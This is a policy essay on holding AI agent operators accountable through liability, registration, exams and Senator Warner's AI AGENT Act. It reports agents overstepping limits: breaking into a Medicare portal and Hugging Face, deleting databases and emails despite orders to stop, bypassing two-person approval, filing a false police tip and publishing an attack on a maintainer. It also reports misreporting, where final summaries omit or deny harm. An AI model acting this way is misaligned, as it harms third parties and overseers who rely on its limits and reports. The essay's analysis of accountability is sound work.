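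The Philadelphia police also learned late that an AI agent had submitted a tip. On July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On one of these, a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

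A call sign would have helped Hugging Face most, provided that the agents had kept it when they left the test environment. It would have helped much less in the other two cases, because an identifier is useful to someone who has noticed a problem and wants to know who caused it. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police seem to have been looking for anyone. Both needed the operator to check its own agents and tell them about the problem.

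Operators may not know what their agents have done either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from the previous January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious. A hobbyist has no security team, but reading one agent's log is a much smaller job.

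A rule that operators must report incidents would do little unless they also had to keep records and check them. The rule would need a deadline that starts when the operator discovers the incident, and an official contact who reads the reports promptly. Operators can report an incident to the victim without publishing everything. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it had notified each government agency involved.

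The developer of an AI agent isn't always its operator. Anthropic mentions another incident that occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. Because the institute ran the test, it was the operator by the criteria of access and the power to stop the agent, so a government body would have had to answer for what the agent did.

### Liability without a licence

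A victim who can find the operator may be able to sue even without a licensing scheme. The usual claim would be negligence, which requires the victim to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Some other legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and these are hard to apply to an AI agent because it has no intentions in the human sense. Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin worry that people could escape liability under those rules by using AI. They want courts to judge an agent's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and to hold the people behind the agent responsible if its conduct doesn't meet them.

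Ayres and Balkin find several ways to hold people liable for AI agents under existing law. A principal can be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee's acts at work. People can also be liable for carelessly training or supervising an agent, designing it badly, or hosting it when they should have foreseen the harm. As a general rule, they say people should owe at least as much care when using an AI agent as when using a human one.

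Some rules for software agents are already law. A Connecticut statute recognises contracts that electronic agents make with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. In a case that Desai and Riedl discuss, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline refused to honour it and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument. Other rules are only proposals. Ayres and Balkin, for example, propose that courts should presume an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does.

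MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have trouble showing reasonable care. They gave the agent the means to publish, or let it acquire them, and supervised it with replies of a few words. Ayres and Balkin say that people who use a language model to write about others should take reasonable steps to check the result before spreading it, because models invent things. Their advice is about a person who decides to publish, whereas this operator denied reading the post. It would be strange if being less attentive made the operator less liable. But Shambaugh would still need the operator's name to bring a claim.

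Treating an agent like an employee also requires deciding whether its conduct served the operator's purposes, which can be difficult. An employer generally isn't vicariously liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was still pursuing the research that OpenAI had given it, so by analogy OpenAI would be responsible. The attack on Shambaugh is less clear. The operator wanted the agent to contribute to scientific software, and insulting a maintainer didn't further that purpose, but the agent wrote the post in reaction to his rejection of its code.

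Liability also has little effect when nobody can show a loss, because a negligence claim normally requires actual damage. Anthropic said that the unintended actions it reported in October had minimal real-world impact, and the police never acted on the false tip. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives operators little reason to report near misses, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet about them.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that humans should stay responsible. They object to describing software as negligent or as having intentions, because this encourages people to credit it with human capacities. If legislators made agents legal persons, companies could use them to avoid liability, much as Air Canada tried to do. Desai and Riedl would rather build limits into the software. An agent often reaches other services through an API, an interface that lets one program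 send requests to another, and the service can decide which requests to accept. Online retailers in the United States already handle more than $1 trillion in sales using such controls.

That is a good answer to the worry that an agent might order a thousand pizzas, since the shop can refuse the order or ask for confirmation. But an interface can contain an agent only if the agent can't find a flaw in it, and some agents are now very good at finding them. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

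### Thin and thick identity

Suing an operator depends on linking an AI's action to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues call this link thin identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Officials who found an unlicensed agent would need the same link. Even operators who mean no harm have reasons to obscure it, because anyone who runs an agent risks being liable for it. Starting another copy of an agent is also much easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company.

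Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need thick identity, which distinguishes the agents themselves from one another. One practical reason is that the human behind an agent may be dead, abroad, impossible to find or unable to pay.

Their main argument would apply even to an operator who is rich and easy to find. Suppose that a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can punish only Walmart. The company might have screened or supervised the employee better, but often it couldn't have known what the employee was planning. The employee knew and could have chosen not to kill anyone. Careful operators are in the same position as Walmart, the argument goes, because they can't predict everything an agent will do and can't watch every step without losing the benefit of delegating. Penalties should therefore reach the agent itself, for example by taking away money or computing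 power it needs for its goals.

Such penalties work only if they fall on whoever is responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If the twins share the same aims, Anna can confess to everything while Betty carries on, and copies of an agent could do the same.

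The Walmart example shows that holding operators liable leaves some harm undeterred, but not that penalising agents would deter it. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, and they have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Adjusting to payoffs in a simulation, though, is quite different from holding back because a court might seize assets months later. An operator who finds that an agent is misbehaving can also shut it down or restrict its access without finding out what it values.

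The argument for thick identity still matters for licensing because it implies that some agents will cause harm even when their operators are competent and careful. An exam can't prevent that harm, but strict liability would at least determine who pays for it.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose to supply both kinds of identity through the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate unique to the company, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the certificate.

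In theory, thick identity would follow from an A-corp's need to protect its money and computing power. A manager that gave control to agents with different goals could lose those resources, so it would have reason to choose and check its subordinates carefully. Badly run A-corps would tend to go out of business. Victims could sue the A-corp, and its owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

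The founders of an A-corp would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. This is stricter than Delaware's rule for limited liability companies, whose founding document doesn't have to name the owners. Delaware does require a corporation's directors to be human. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law already leaves room for software to control a business. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, wanted to ban algorithms from running companies because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime.

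An A-corp must have a human owner, but that person may not be an operator in the sense used here. Owners would have to give their names and hand over the certificate, but could then let the AIs set tasks and grant each other access. An amateur station run this way would have a licensee but no control operator. A legislature could narrow the gap by requiring every owner to keep the ability to suspend the certificate and to be reachable when someone reports a problem.

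Suspending it would stop the company from signing contracts or borrowing money, but not from doing things that need no legal recognition, such as breaking into a computer system, as the agent in the Medicare portal did. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce their scheme by controlling access to American markets and computing power, which would leave much of the enforcement to the businesses that sell computing. Victims might also be unable to collect much, because an owner could put very little money into an A-corp, let it take large risks and then argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the AIs would do.

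## Should operators have to pass an exam

A competence licence, unlike registration, requires operators to first pass a test on running an agent safely. According to DLA Piper (2026), Senator Warner's draft bill would require certain providers of agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission before acting for users, but they would not have to pass an exam.

Product approval tests the agent instead of the operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company privately evaluate an agent and give the developer a certificate that the agent acts with no more than a stated degree of independence. Other proposals would license the people who build AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI projects. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, discusses a law article that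 proposes licensing engineers much as states license doctors, and doubts that the idea is feasible. None of these schemes would have checked whether MJ Rathbun's operator knew how to supervise an agent.

### Proposals to license users and agents

The nearest thing to an operator's exam is a proposal for an "AI driver's licence". Anyone who wanted to use a system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act would have to study online, prove their identity and pass a test. The proposal's proponents guess this would take five to twelve hours in all. An international standards body would write the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies offering the systems would have to check that their customers held one. The licence would cost little and come in a single class, with no background check.

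The proposal mainly targets misuse, but an exam wouldn't stop a malicious operator. The scope also fits agents poorly, because the high-risk category covers AI in fields such as healthcare, transport and law enforcement, and would probably exclude a hobbyist's coding agent.

Sinead Bovell proposes in *Should AI Agents Require a License?* that only agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets need a licence. A licensing body, which she models on Visa and calls BISA, would verify that the buyer of such an agent is a legal person, as a bank does for a new account. The buyer would be responsible for the agent's purchases, as they are for those on their own credit card. An airline would have to check the agent's licence before selling it a ticket, and BISA could revoke the licence after a fraud or shut down a hacked agent. A company could hold one corporate licence for all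 its agents that negotiate with outsiders or handle large transactions.

Bovell's scheme has no exam, so it amounts to registration that the registry can cancel. Its advantage is that the check is done by a business that is about to take money and has reason to be careful. But it wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun, which didn't buy or sign anything, as far as anyone knows.

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing AI. The FCC oversees more than three million licences, including those of radio amateurs. In Wheeler's experience, commercial licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters, for example, gradually shed many of the public duties attached to theirs. He also expects "pirate AI". The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap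 transmitter, and free AI models are at least as easy to obtain as that equipment.

Wheeler would keep two parts of the licensing proposal: standards of behaviour and a specialised agency to enforce them on everyone. He compares this to the FCC's rules for gadgets that emit radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet a limit on interference, but the FCC didn't tell the manufacturer how to build it.

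He was arguing against Altman's proposal to license a few large developers, and some of his argument doesn't apply to operators. A broadcaster's licence is valuable because nobody else may use the frequency, whereas the FCC will give an amateur licence to anyone who passes the exam. His point about standards does apply, and it counts against requiring an exam. If operators should cap their agents' spending and answer complaints, a legislature can require that of all of them, whether or not they have passed a test.

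### Ignorance, indifference and malice

An exam can prevent harm only where operators would have acted differently had they known more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates malicious operators from benign ones. Among cases with benign operators, it separates operator mistakes, such as a bad configuration, from the agent's own failures and attacks by outsiders. An exam's usefulness also depends on whether operators don't know about a risk or know about it and ignore it.

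The largest collections of incidents don't record this, though they give some clues. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, verified 244 reports and kept 199 in which an agent's own choice had caused the harm or let an attack succeed. Of these, 72 did damage outside a laboratory or demonstration, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common causes, which a careful operator can often prevent, were an agent acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 incidents), and an agent that could do something drastic without a limit or a second check (21).

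These figures can't show that malice is rare, because the researchers excluded incidents with a malicious owner. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 92 failures without an adversary among 487 records, and warn that published reports can't show how often agents fail.

The most common damage in the 72 incidents was loss of data. In the best-known cases, the loss fell on the operators or their own businesses, so the operators already had every reason to be careful. Governments usually justify compulsory licences by the danger to other people.

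Published accounts of individual cases allow a rough judgement about whose fault each one was.

| Incident | Main fault | Would an exam have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agents left open to the internet | Mostly operators' ignorance | Often |
| Outage involving Amazon's agent Kiro | The company's permission settings | Possibly |
| Loss of family photographs to Claude Cowork | Developer, and perhaps the user's lack of a backup | Possibly |
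| Deletion of DataTalks.Club's database | An expert's carelessness | Probably not |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Operator's indifference, or malice if the operator lied | Probably not |
| Deletion of a Replit customer's database | Developer | Probably not |
| Deletion of a safety researcher's emails by OpenClaw | Developer | Probably not |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | An AI company acting as developer and operator | No |

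The exposed OpenClaw agents are the best evidence of operators' ignorance. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports that about 500,000 copies of the program were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 by known methods. OpenClaw's designers meant its gateway, a component that handles communication, to be reachable only from the computer it runs on. Some operators exposed the gateway on purpose, but others did so through a wrong setting or by putting the program on a rented server. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that students and office workers now run the program and often can't recognise an attack. In one case, clicking a malicious link was enough to give an attacker control. An hour's instruction would probably have helped many of these people.

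Alexey Grigorev, who runs the learning community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud when his coding agent wiped the systems behind a different site, his course platform, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent had run a command in Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure. Grigorev didn't need instruction. "I teach Terraform," he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, where he takes the blame. Any exam for the general public would be easier than the material he teaches.

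*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kiro case, in which an agent that was supposed to fix a bug inherited an engineer's high-level access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. A service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon's account supports an exam better than the paper's does, because inherited access is easy to teach. But if Amazon's engineers can make this mistake, a basic certificate may not offer much protection.

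In the cases listed in the table as the developer's fault, the users had given sensible instructions. Replit's customer had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but the development work shared a database with the live site. The researcher had told OpenClaw only to suggest deletions. The program then condensed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails despite repeated orders to stop.

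MJ Rathbun's operator barely supervised the agent, but apparently not out of ignorance, since they knew enough to isolate it from their own data and didn't take similar care to protect other people.

Fatigue produces much the same result in people who do care. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, and often found more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, the agent software to 218 and the user's review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent had been acting on automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also monitored agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task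 felt, how far they trusted the agent, and how busy or tired they were, and a certificate wouldn't have given them more time.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. The share of those seven that people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among those who set rules in advance than among those who judged each action separately. The rule-setters had mostly chosen "ask me", and then said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group, a person had approved 133. Yan didn't test whether training helps, but an exam that only taught people to choose "ask me" could leave them no safer.

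### What an exam could teach

An exam would help most where operators commonly hold a false belief. Many seem to think an agent will obey a rule if they state it firmly enough. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents on isolated computers and ran current models through them. In the replications they failed most consistently, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message only lowered this to between 67% and 80%. Pointing out a safe way to do the job, such as a command that runs tests on a temporary database, lowered it to between 17% and 60%.

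Limits outside the model worked better. In replications with defences such as restricted logins, spending caps or a request for confirmation, the five models did harm in 1% to 7% of sessions. Confirmation prevented harm entirely, but the simulated user approved only what the task required, and Yan's participants were far less strict. One model also finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation, 26% (7 of 27) compared with 40% (94 of 234) with no defence.

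A syllabus based on these findings might have six parts:

- *Access limits.* Candidates would learn to keep live systems and irreplaceable files out of the agent's reach, to make backups, and to check that strangers can't connect to the agent.
- *Credentials.* An agent should have its own login with the fewest permissions that will do, because one that borrows a person's login gets all of that person's powers.
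- *Spending caps.* The bank or shop should enforce the cap. OpenAI's Operator, asked only to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 on a journalist's card.
- *Logs.* Operators should check what has changed and not rely on the agent's summary. In the replications, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.
- *Stopping an agent.* Candidates would practise cutting off its access as well as telling it to stop. They would also learn when stopping is too slow. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.
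- *Duties to third parties.* Operators should know where agents are welcome, read what theirs publishes about people, answer complaints and report incidents.

Multiple-choice questions like those in the amateur radio exam could cover the last part and some of the facts. A practical test would be better for the rest. The examiner could give the candidate a badly configured agent and ask them to find the fault before starting it. The replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues would be a useful model because they contain only invented data, use software to determine whether harm has occurred, and cost an average of $3.28 each to build.

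### Who would have to take it

Beginners in amateur radio get fewer frequencies and less power. The equivalent for AI agents would be to limit what a beginner's agent can do. Classifying the underlying models would work less well, because the same model can be harmless in one set-up and dangerous in another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 695 incidents, finding that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does before it returns to them.

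A scheme with four tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What the agent can do | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search, read and draft, while a person sends or publishes the result | Nothing |
| 2 | Change the operator's own files, or spend up to a low cap that someone else enforces | A short lesson during set-up |
| 3 | Contact strangers, post in public or spend more, with nobody watching | A written exam |
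| 4 | Change other people's systems, sign contracts, move large sums or start agents that can do these things | A written and a practical exam |

Where a company is the operator, its responsible staff would take the exam and its customers wouldn't.

Suppose Ruth owns a bicycle shop and runs an agent on her office computer. At first it drafts replies to customers, which she reads and sends, so she is in tier 1. She then lets it order inner tubes with a $200 prepaid card. That is tier 2, because the card company enforces the limit. In the busy spring season, she lets it email suppliers it finds online and answer reviews of the shop overnight. Strangers now deal with an agent that nobody is watching, so she needs to pass the written exam. If she also let it sign supply contracts, she would need to pass the practical exam too.

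Ruth moves from tier 2 to tier 3 by changing a setting, and she may not realise that this matters legally. An email provider could ask for a licence number before letting an agent write to new addresses unattended. Without that check, she would probably find out about the exam after a complaint.

Because the scheme is based on risk to other people, the line would also produce some odd results. Ruth would need a licence before her agent could thank a reviewer at midnight, but not to run an agent in tier 2 that could lose all her own records. MJ Rathbun would have been in tier 3, and its operator could probably have passed the required test easily.

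### Evidence from other licences

Nobody seems to have tested an exam for operators of AI agents, but economists have studied compulsory licences for many occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) covers occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued licensed workers more, which made up for about 80% of the rise in prices. Overall, Kleiner and Soltas estimated an average loss equal to 12% of the value that workers and customers gain from an occupation.

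In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied records from a large website where Americans hire people for home improvements. Where licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. However, customer ratings are a poor measure of harm to bystanders, and preventing that harm is the main reason to license operators.

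Early laws on midwives are a more encouraging example. American states and cities introduced them at different times between 1900 and 1940, and *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses those differences to compare places before and after. It finds that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Infection killed many women in childbirth, and basic hygiene could prevent much of it. An exam for operators would work best under similar conditions, where a few simple precautions prevent serious harm and many people don't know them. The case of the exposed OpenClaw agents fits that description, but most of the other incidents don't.

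In the late 1970s, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to a long driving course, a short one or neither. The long course produced no lasting reduction in crashes. A later analysis found that the teenagers assigned to it were more likely to get a licence and more likely to crash. An exam for operators could backfire in the same way if a certificate encouraged people to run agents they would not otherwise run.

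Graduated licences have done better. They let new drivers onto the road in stages, typically with limits on driving at night or with young passengers. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane and found a median fall of 15.5% in crash rates among 16-year-olds in the first year. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crashes across US states over about two decades. Where states restricted both night driving and passengers, the rate was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. The restrictions may have delayed some fatal crashes rather than prevented them.

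These results support the tiers more than the exam. Keeping beginners off the road at night resembles keeping a new operator's agent away from strangers and large payments, and neither restriction depends on what someone remembers from a course. The comparison is limited because a driver is in the car and risks being hurt, while an operator may be asleep when the agent does harm, and the harm may fall on someone else.

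### Objections to an exam

Agent software changes so fast that an exam could be out of date within months. A reader of Schneier's post argued that licensing suits fields that move slowly and agree on good practice. The field of AI agents does neither. Some mistakes disappear as models improve. When Wang, Alam and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it avoided five failures that at least four of the earlier models had repeated. But differences between the models they first tested explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between the replicated situations explained 75%. Lessons about logins and backups should therefore last longer than lessons about a particular model. Even so, ten years without a new exam, as in American amateur radio, would be too long for a licence, and two years seems more sensible.

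Candidates could also have an AI take the exam for them or supply the answers. Examiners can prevent this by testing people in person, as volunteers do for amateur radio, but that makes the exam slower and more expensive. Coaching is less of a problem, since candidates who study with an AI tutor still learn the material. It is harder to explain why operators need the knowledge at all if software has it. In the replications, a warning attached to a tool's output, naming the danger and its consequence, reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. Developers could build in such warnings for everybody, including people who would never take an exam. However, developers often won't know which danger to name, as the researchers did.

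People who subscribe to a consumer agent may have few technical choices to make. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in what users can control. Examining someone on spending caps is pointless if their agent doesn't offer them. This is a good reason to leave subscribers out of the scheme and examine the provider's staff instead. The same reason doesn't apply to people who install an agent themselves, because they have many choices to make and nobody else to make them.

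Exempting subscribers revives Wheeler's worry about incumbents. Someone could avoid the exam by paying a large company for a hosted agent, while a person running free software on an old laptop would have to study for it. The burden would fall most heavily on people with little money or time, and on small developers whose users would have to pass the exam. Making the exam free, publishing its questions and setting no cap on how many people can pass would reduce the problem. A legislature could also let unlicensed people run an agent under a licensed person's supervision, as amateur radio does, so that a school or coding club would need only one licence holder.

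## Registration of agents and operators in laws and bills

Registration records an operator or agent without requiring an exam. It would do little to prevent mistakes, but it could have let Shambaugh trace a username to a person. In 2026 American legislators proposed several measures that would create such records or require software to identify itself to the websites it visits.

A legislature can make it illegal for anyone to run an agent without registering. Amateur radio works this way, since transmitting without a licence is illegal even if nobody objects to the signal. Alternatively, registration can be a condition of access to something, such as a website or a payment service, and operators who don't want that access don't have to register. GitHub's requirement for an email address is a very weak example of this, set by a company rather than by law.

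A universal duty to register covers more people but is harder to enforce, because officials have to find the operators who haven't registered. When registration is a condition of access, whoever controls the access checks for it when an operator seeks access, but the rule misses every agent that can manage without that access. An agent that posts insults on a blog hosted on its operator's own server might never have to register.

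### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal, the AI AGENT Act, would make registration a condition of access. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft on June 29, 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

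The introduced bill is probably close to the draft. Both are 25 pages long, have the same official title and cite the same statutes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill matches the draft on the main points. The details below come from the draft, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), so the wording of individual clauses may differ in the introduced bill.

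The bill is mainly about competition. It would require platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States to maintain an interface through which an outside agent could shop, post or change settings for a user, on the same terms as the user. The draft calls an agent that a user has authorised to do this a "custodial user agent". Its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses the interface. In return for registering, the operator would gain access to platforms that might prefer to keep its agent out.

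*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the bill as creating a registry of trusted agents, but the draft requires providers to register. It defines a provider as any entity that "operates or offers" an agent the bill covers. This expressly includes users who run an agent for themselves, so a hobbyist would have to register as well as a company with millions of customers. Registering providers is more practical than registering individual agents. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A register of individual agents would need hundreds of new entries whenever someone started a swarm like that, and most would be out of date within hours.

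Suppose Ruth, the bicycle-shop owner, wants an agent to buy inner tubes on a large online marketplace. If she subscribes to a company's agent, the company registers and she does nothing. If she runs free software on her office computer, she counts as a provider and has to register. She could also let the agent open her own browser, log in with her password and click the buttons. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The draft requires registration only for the new interface, so Ruth could apparently use an agent this way without registering. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, goes further than the draft, stating that only registered agents could act for people on large platforms.

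### What the FTC would check

The FTC could let providers register through self-attestation, by declaring their own compliance with its terms. The FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't say whether an agent could use the interface in the meantime. If it could, a dishonest provider might operate for almost six months before anyone checked its declaration.

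The draft also doesn't list what a registrant must disclose or require anyone to verify a name and address. The FTC might add these requirements in its regulations, but the draft itself is less specific about contact details than the amateur radio rules. It also doesn't specify whether the public could search the register. Under the draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration status, so platforms should at least be able to check them.

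Senator Mark Warner's office justifies registration as a defence against malicious apps that pose as tools for users, citing "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation alone is a weak defence against such apps, since their makers would presumably be willing to attest falsely.

Certification bodies could make the check more rigorous. They would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the bill and periodically assess agents against them. A provider with a current certificate would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut this with evidence. The FTC could not recognise a body that any single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. This rule would still allow three large agent companies to fund a body in equal shares.

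Amateur radio also relies on outside organisations, but its volunteer examiners test a person, whereas the certifiers in the bill would assess the agent and the provider's practices. Ruth could therefore run a certified agent without knowing how to cap its spending.

### Duties to the user, and to everybody else

Registered providers would owe users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent must protect the user's data and use it only for the service the user asked for. It may not favour itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It needs specific permission to pass any authority to an agent run by someone else, and that agent then owes the user the same duties. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

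These duties suit a subscriber who relies on a company, but they make little sense for a hobbyist, who would owe loyalty to himself. They also do little for people like Shambaugh, because most of them protect only the user, who in his case was MJ Rathbun's operator. The duty of prudence doesn't name a beneficiary, so the FTC might read it to cover outsiders too, but the complaints procedure mentions only users, platforms and agents.

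Record-keeping has the same limitation. An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except those the user has told it to delete. That exception protects a subscriber's privacy, but it would also permit a malicious person running their own agent to destroy the evidence. A bill meant to help victims would have to require operators to keep some records for a fixed period, even if the user wanted them deleted.

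The draft leaves preventing harm to other parties for later. It would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's agreement binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

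### Deregistration and refusal

The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider, or an agent it runs, violated these duties. A single violation would probably not be enough for removal, because the draft treats a "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent as the provider's own, and Warner's office refers to removing providers with repeat violations. The FTC could also impose fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation, so a company with a million subscribers would risk far larger fines than a hobbyist who is the only user of his agent.

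A deregistered operator would lose the right to use the platforms' interfaces, but could still run the agent on smaller websites, and perhaps on large ones through a browser. This penalty is much narrower than losing an amateur licence, which takes away the right to transmit at all.

The draft's clause on access rights would let platforms refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, or if the user has withdrawn consent. Platforms could also set security standards and turn away agents that fail them. To stop platforms from using security as an excuse to shut out competitors, the draft would make them explain each refusal on security grounds to the provider and the FTC, and give the provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which would publish the platforms' reports with personal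 and commercially sensitive details removed.

The bill would also let platforms charge for heavy use. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. This is one of the bill's few provisions on something like radio interference, though such charges wouldn't have saved the matplotlib maintainers any time.

### Goodman's criticisms

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, has three main doubts about the June draft, one of them technical. She thinks regulators need reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that the technology to produce them doesn't exist. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. She doesn't consider this problem fatal, because a law can push an industry to develop the technology it lacks if the institutions behind the law are strong enough.

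Warner's supporters could also reply that the draft requires only records of an agent's actions. Software can log each command and purchase without explaining the model's reasoning. These records are enough to find out whose agent did something, but they are less useful for enforcing the duty of loyalty, because the same purchase could be an honest misjudgement or a favour to a seller.

Goodman's next concern is loyalty. People choose products for price, quality, status and ethics, which often conflict. An agent has to guess how a user would weigh them, and an investigator may find it hard to tell a mistaken guess from self-dealing. Supporters could answer that courts already judge whether financial advisers and trustees were loyal without knowing what they were thinking, and that the FTC could look for patterns. If an agent sends most of its users to a seller that pays its provider, the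 FTC would not need to know why it made any particular recommendation.

Goodman's last doubt is that some of the bill's provisions, especially registration, may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An agency that can deregister agent providers could favour companies friendly to the government. Independent certifiers would help a little, but the draft lets the FTC choose which certifiers to recognise and leaves deregistration entirely to the FTC. A stronger safeguard would be to have the FTC publish its reasons each time it removed a provider, as the draft already expects platforms to do when they refuse an agent.

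All three criticisms matter less for a plain register of names, which needs no theory of loyalty and gives officials little to decide. Much of the difficulty in Warner's bill comes from combining a register with consumer protection and competition policy.

### Inventories inside organisations

A House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, instead calls for organisations to keep track of the agents on their own systems. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives the date of introduction as September 9, 2026.

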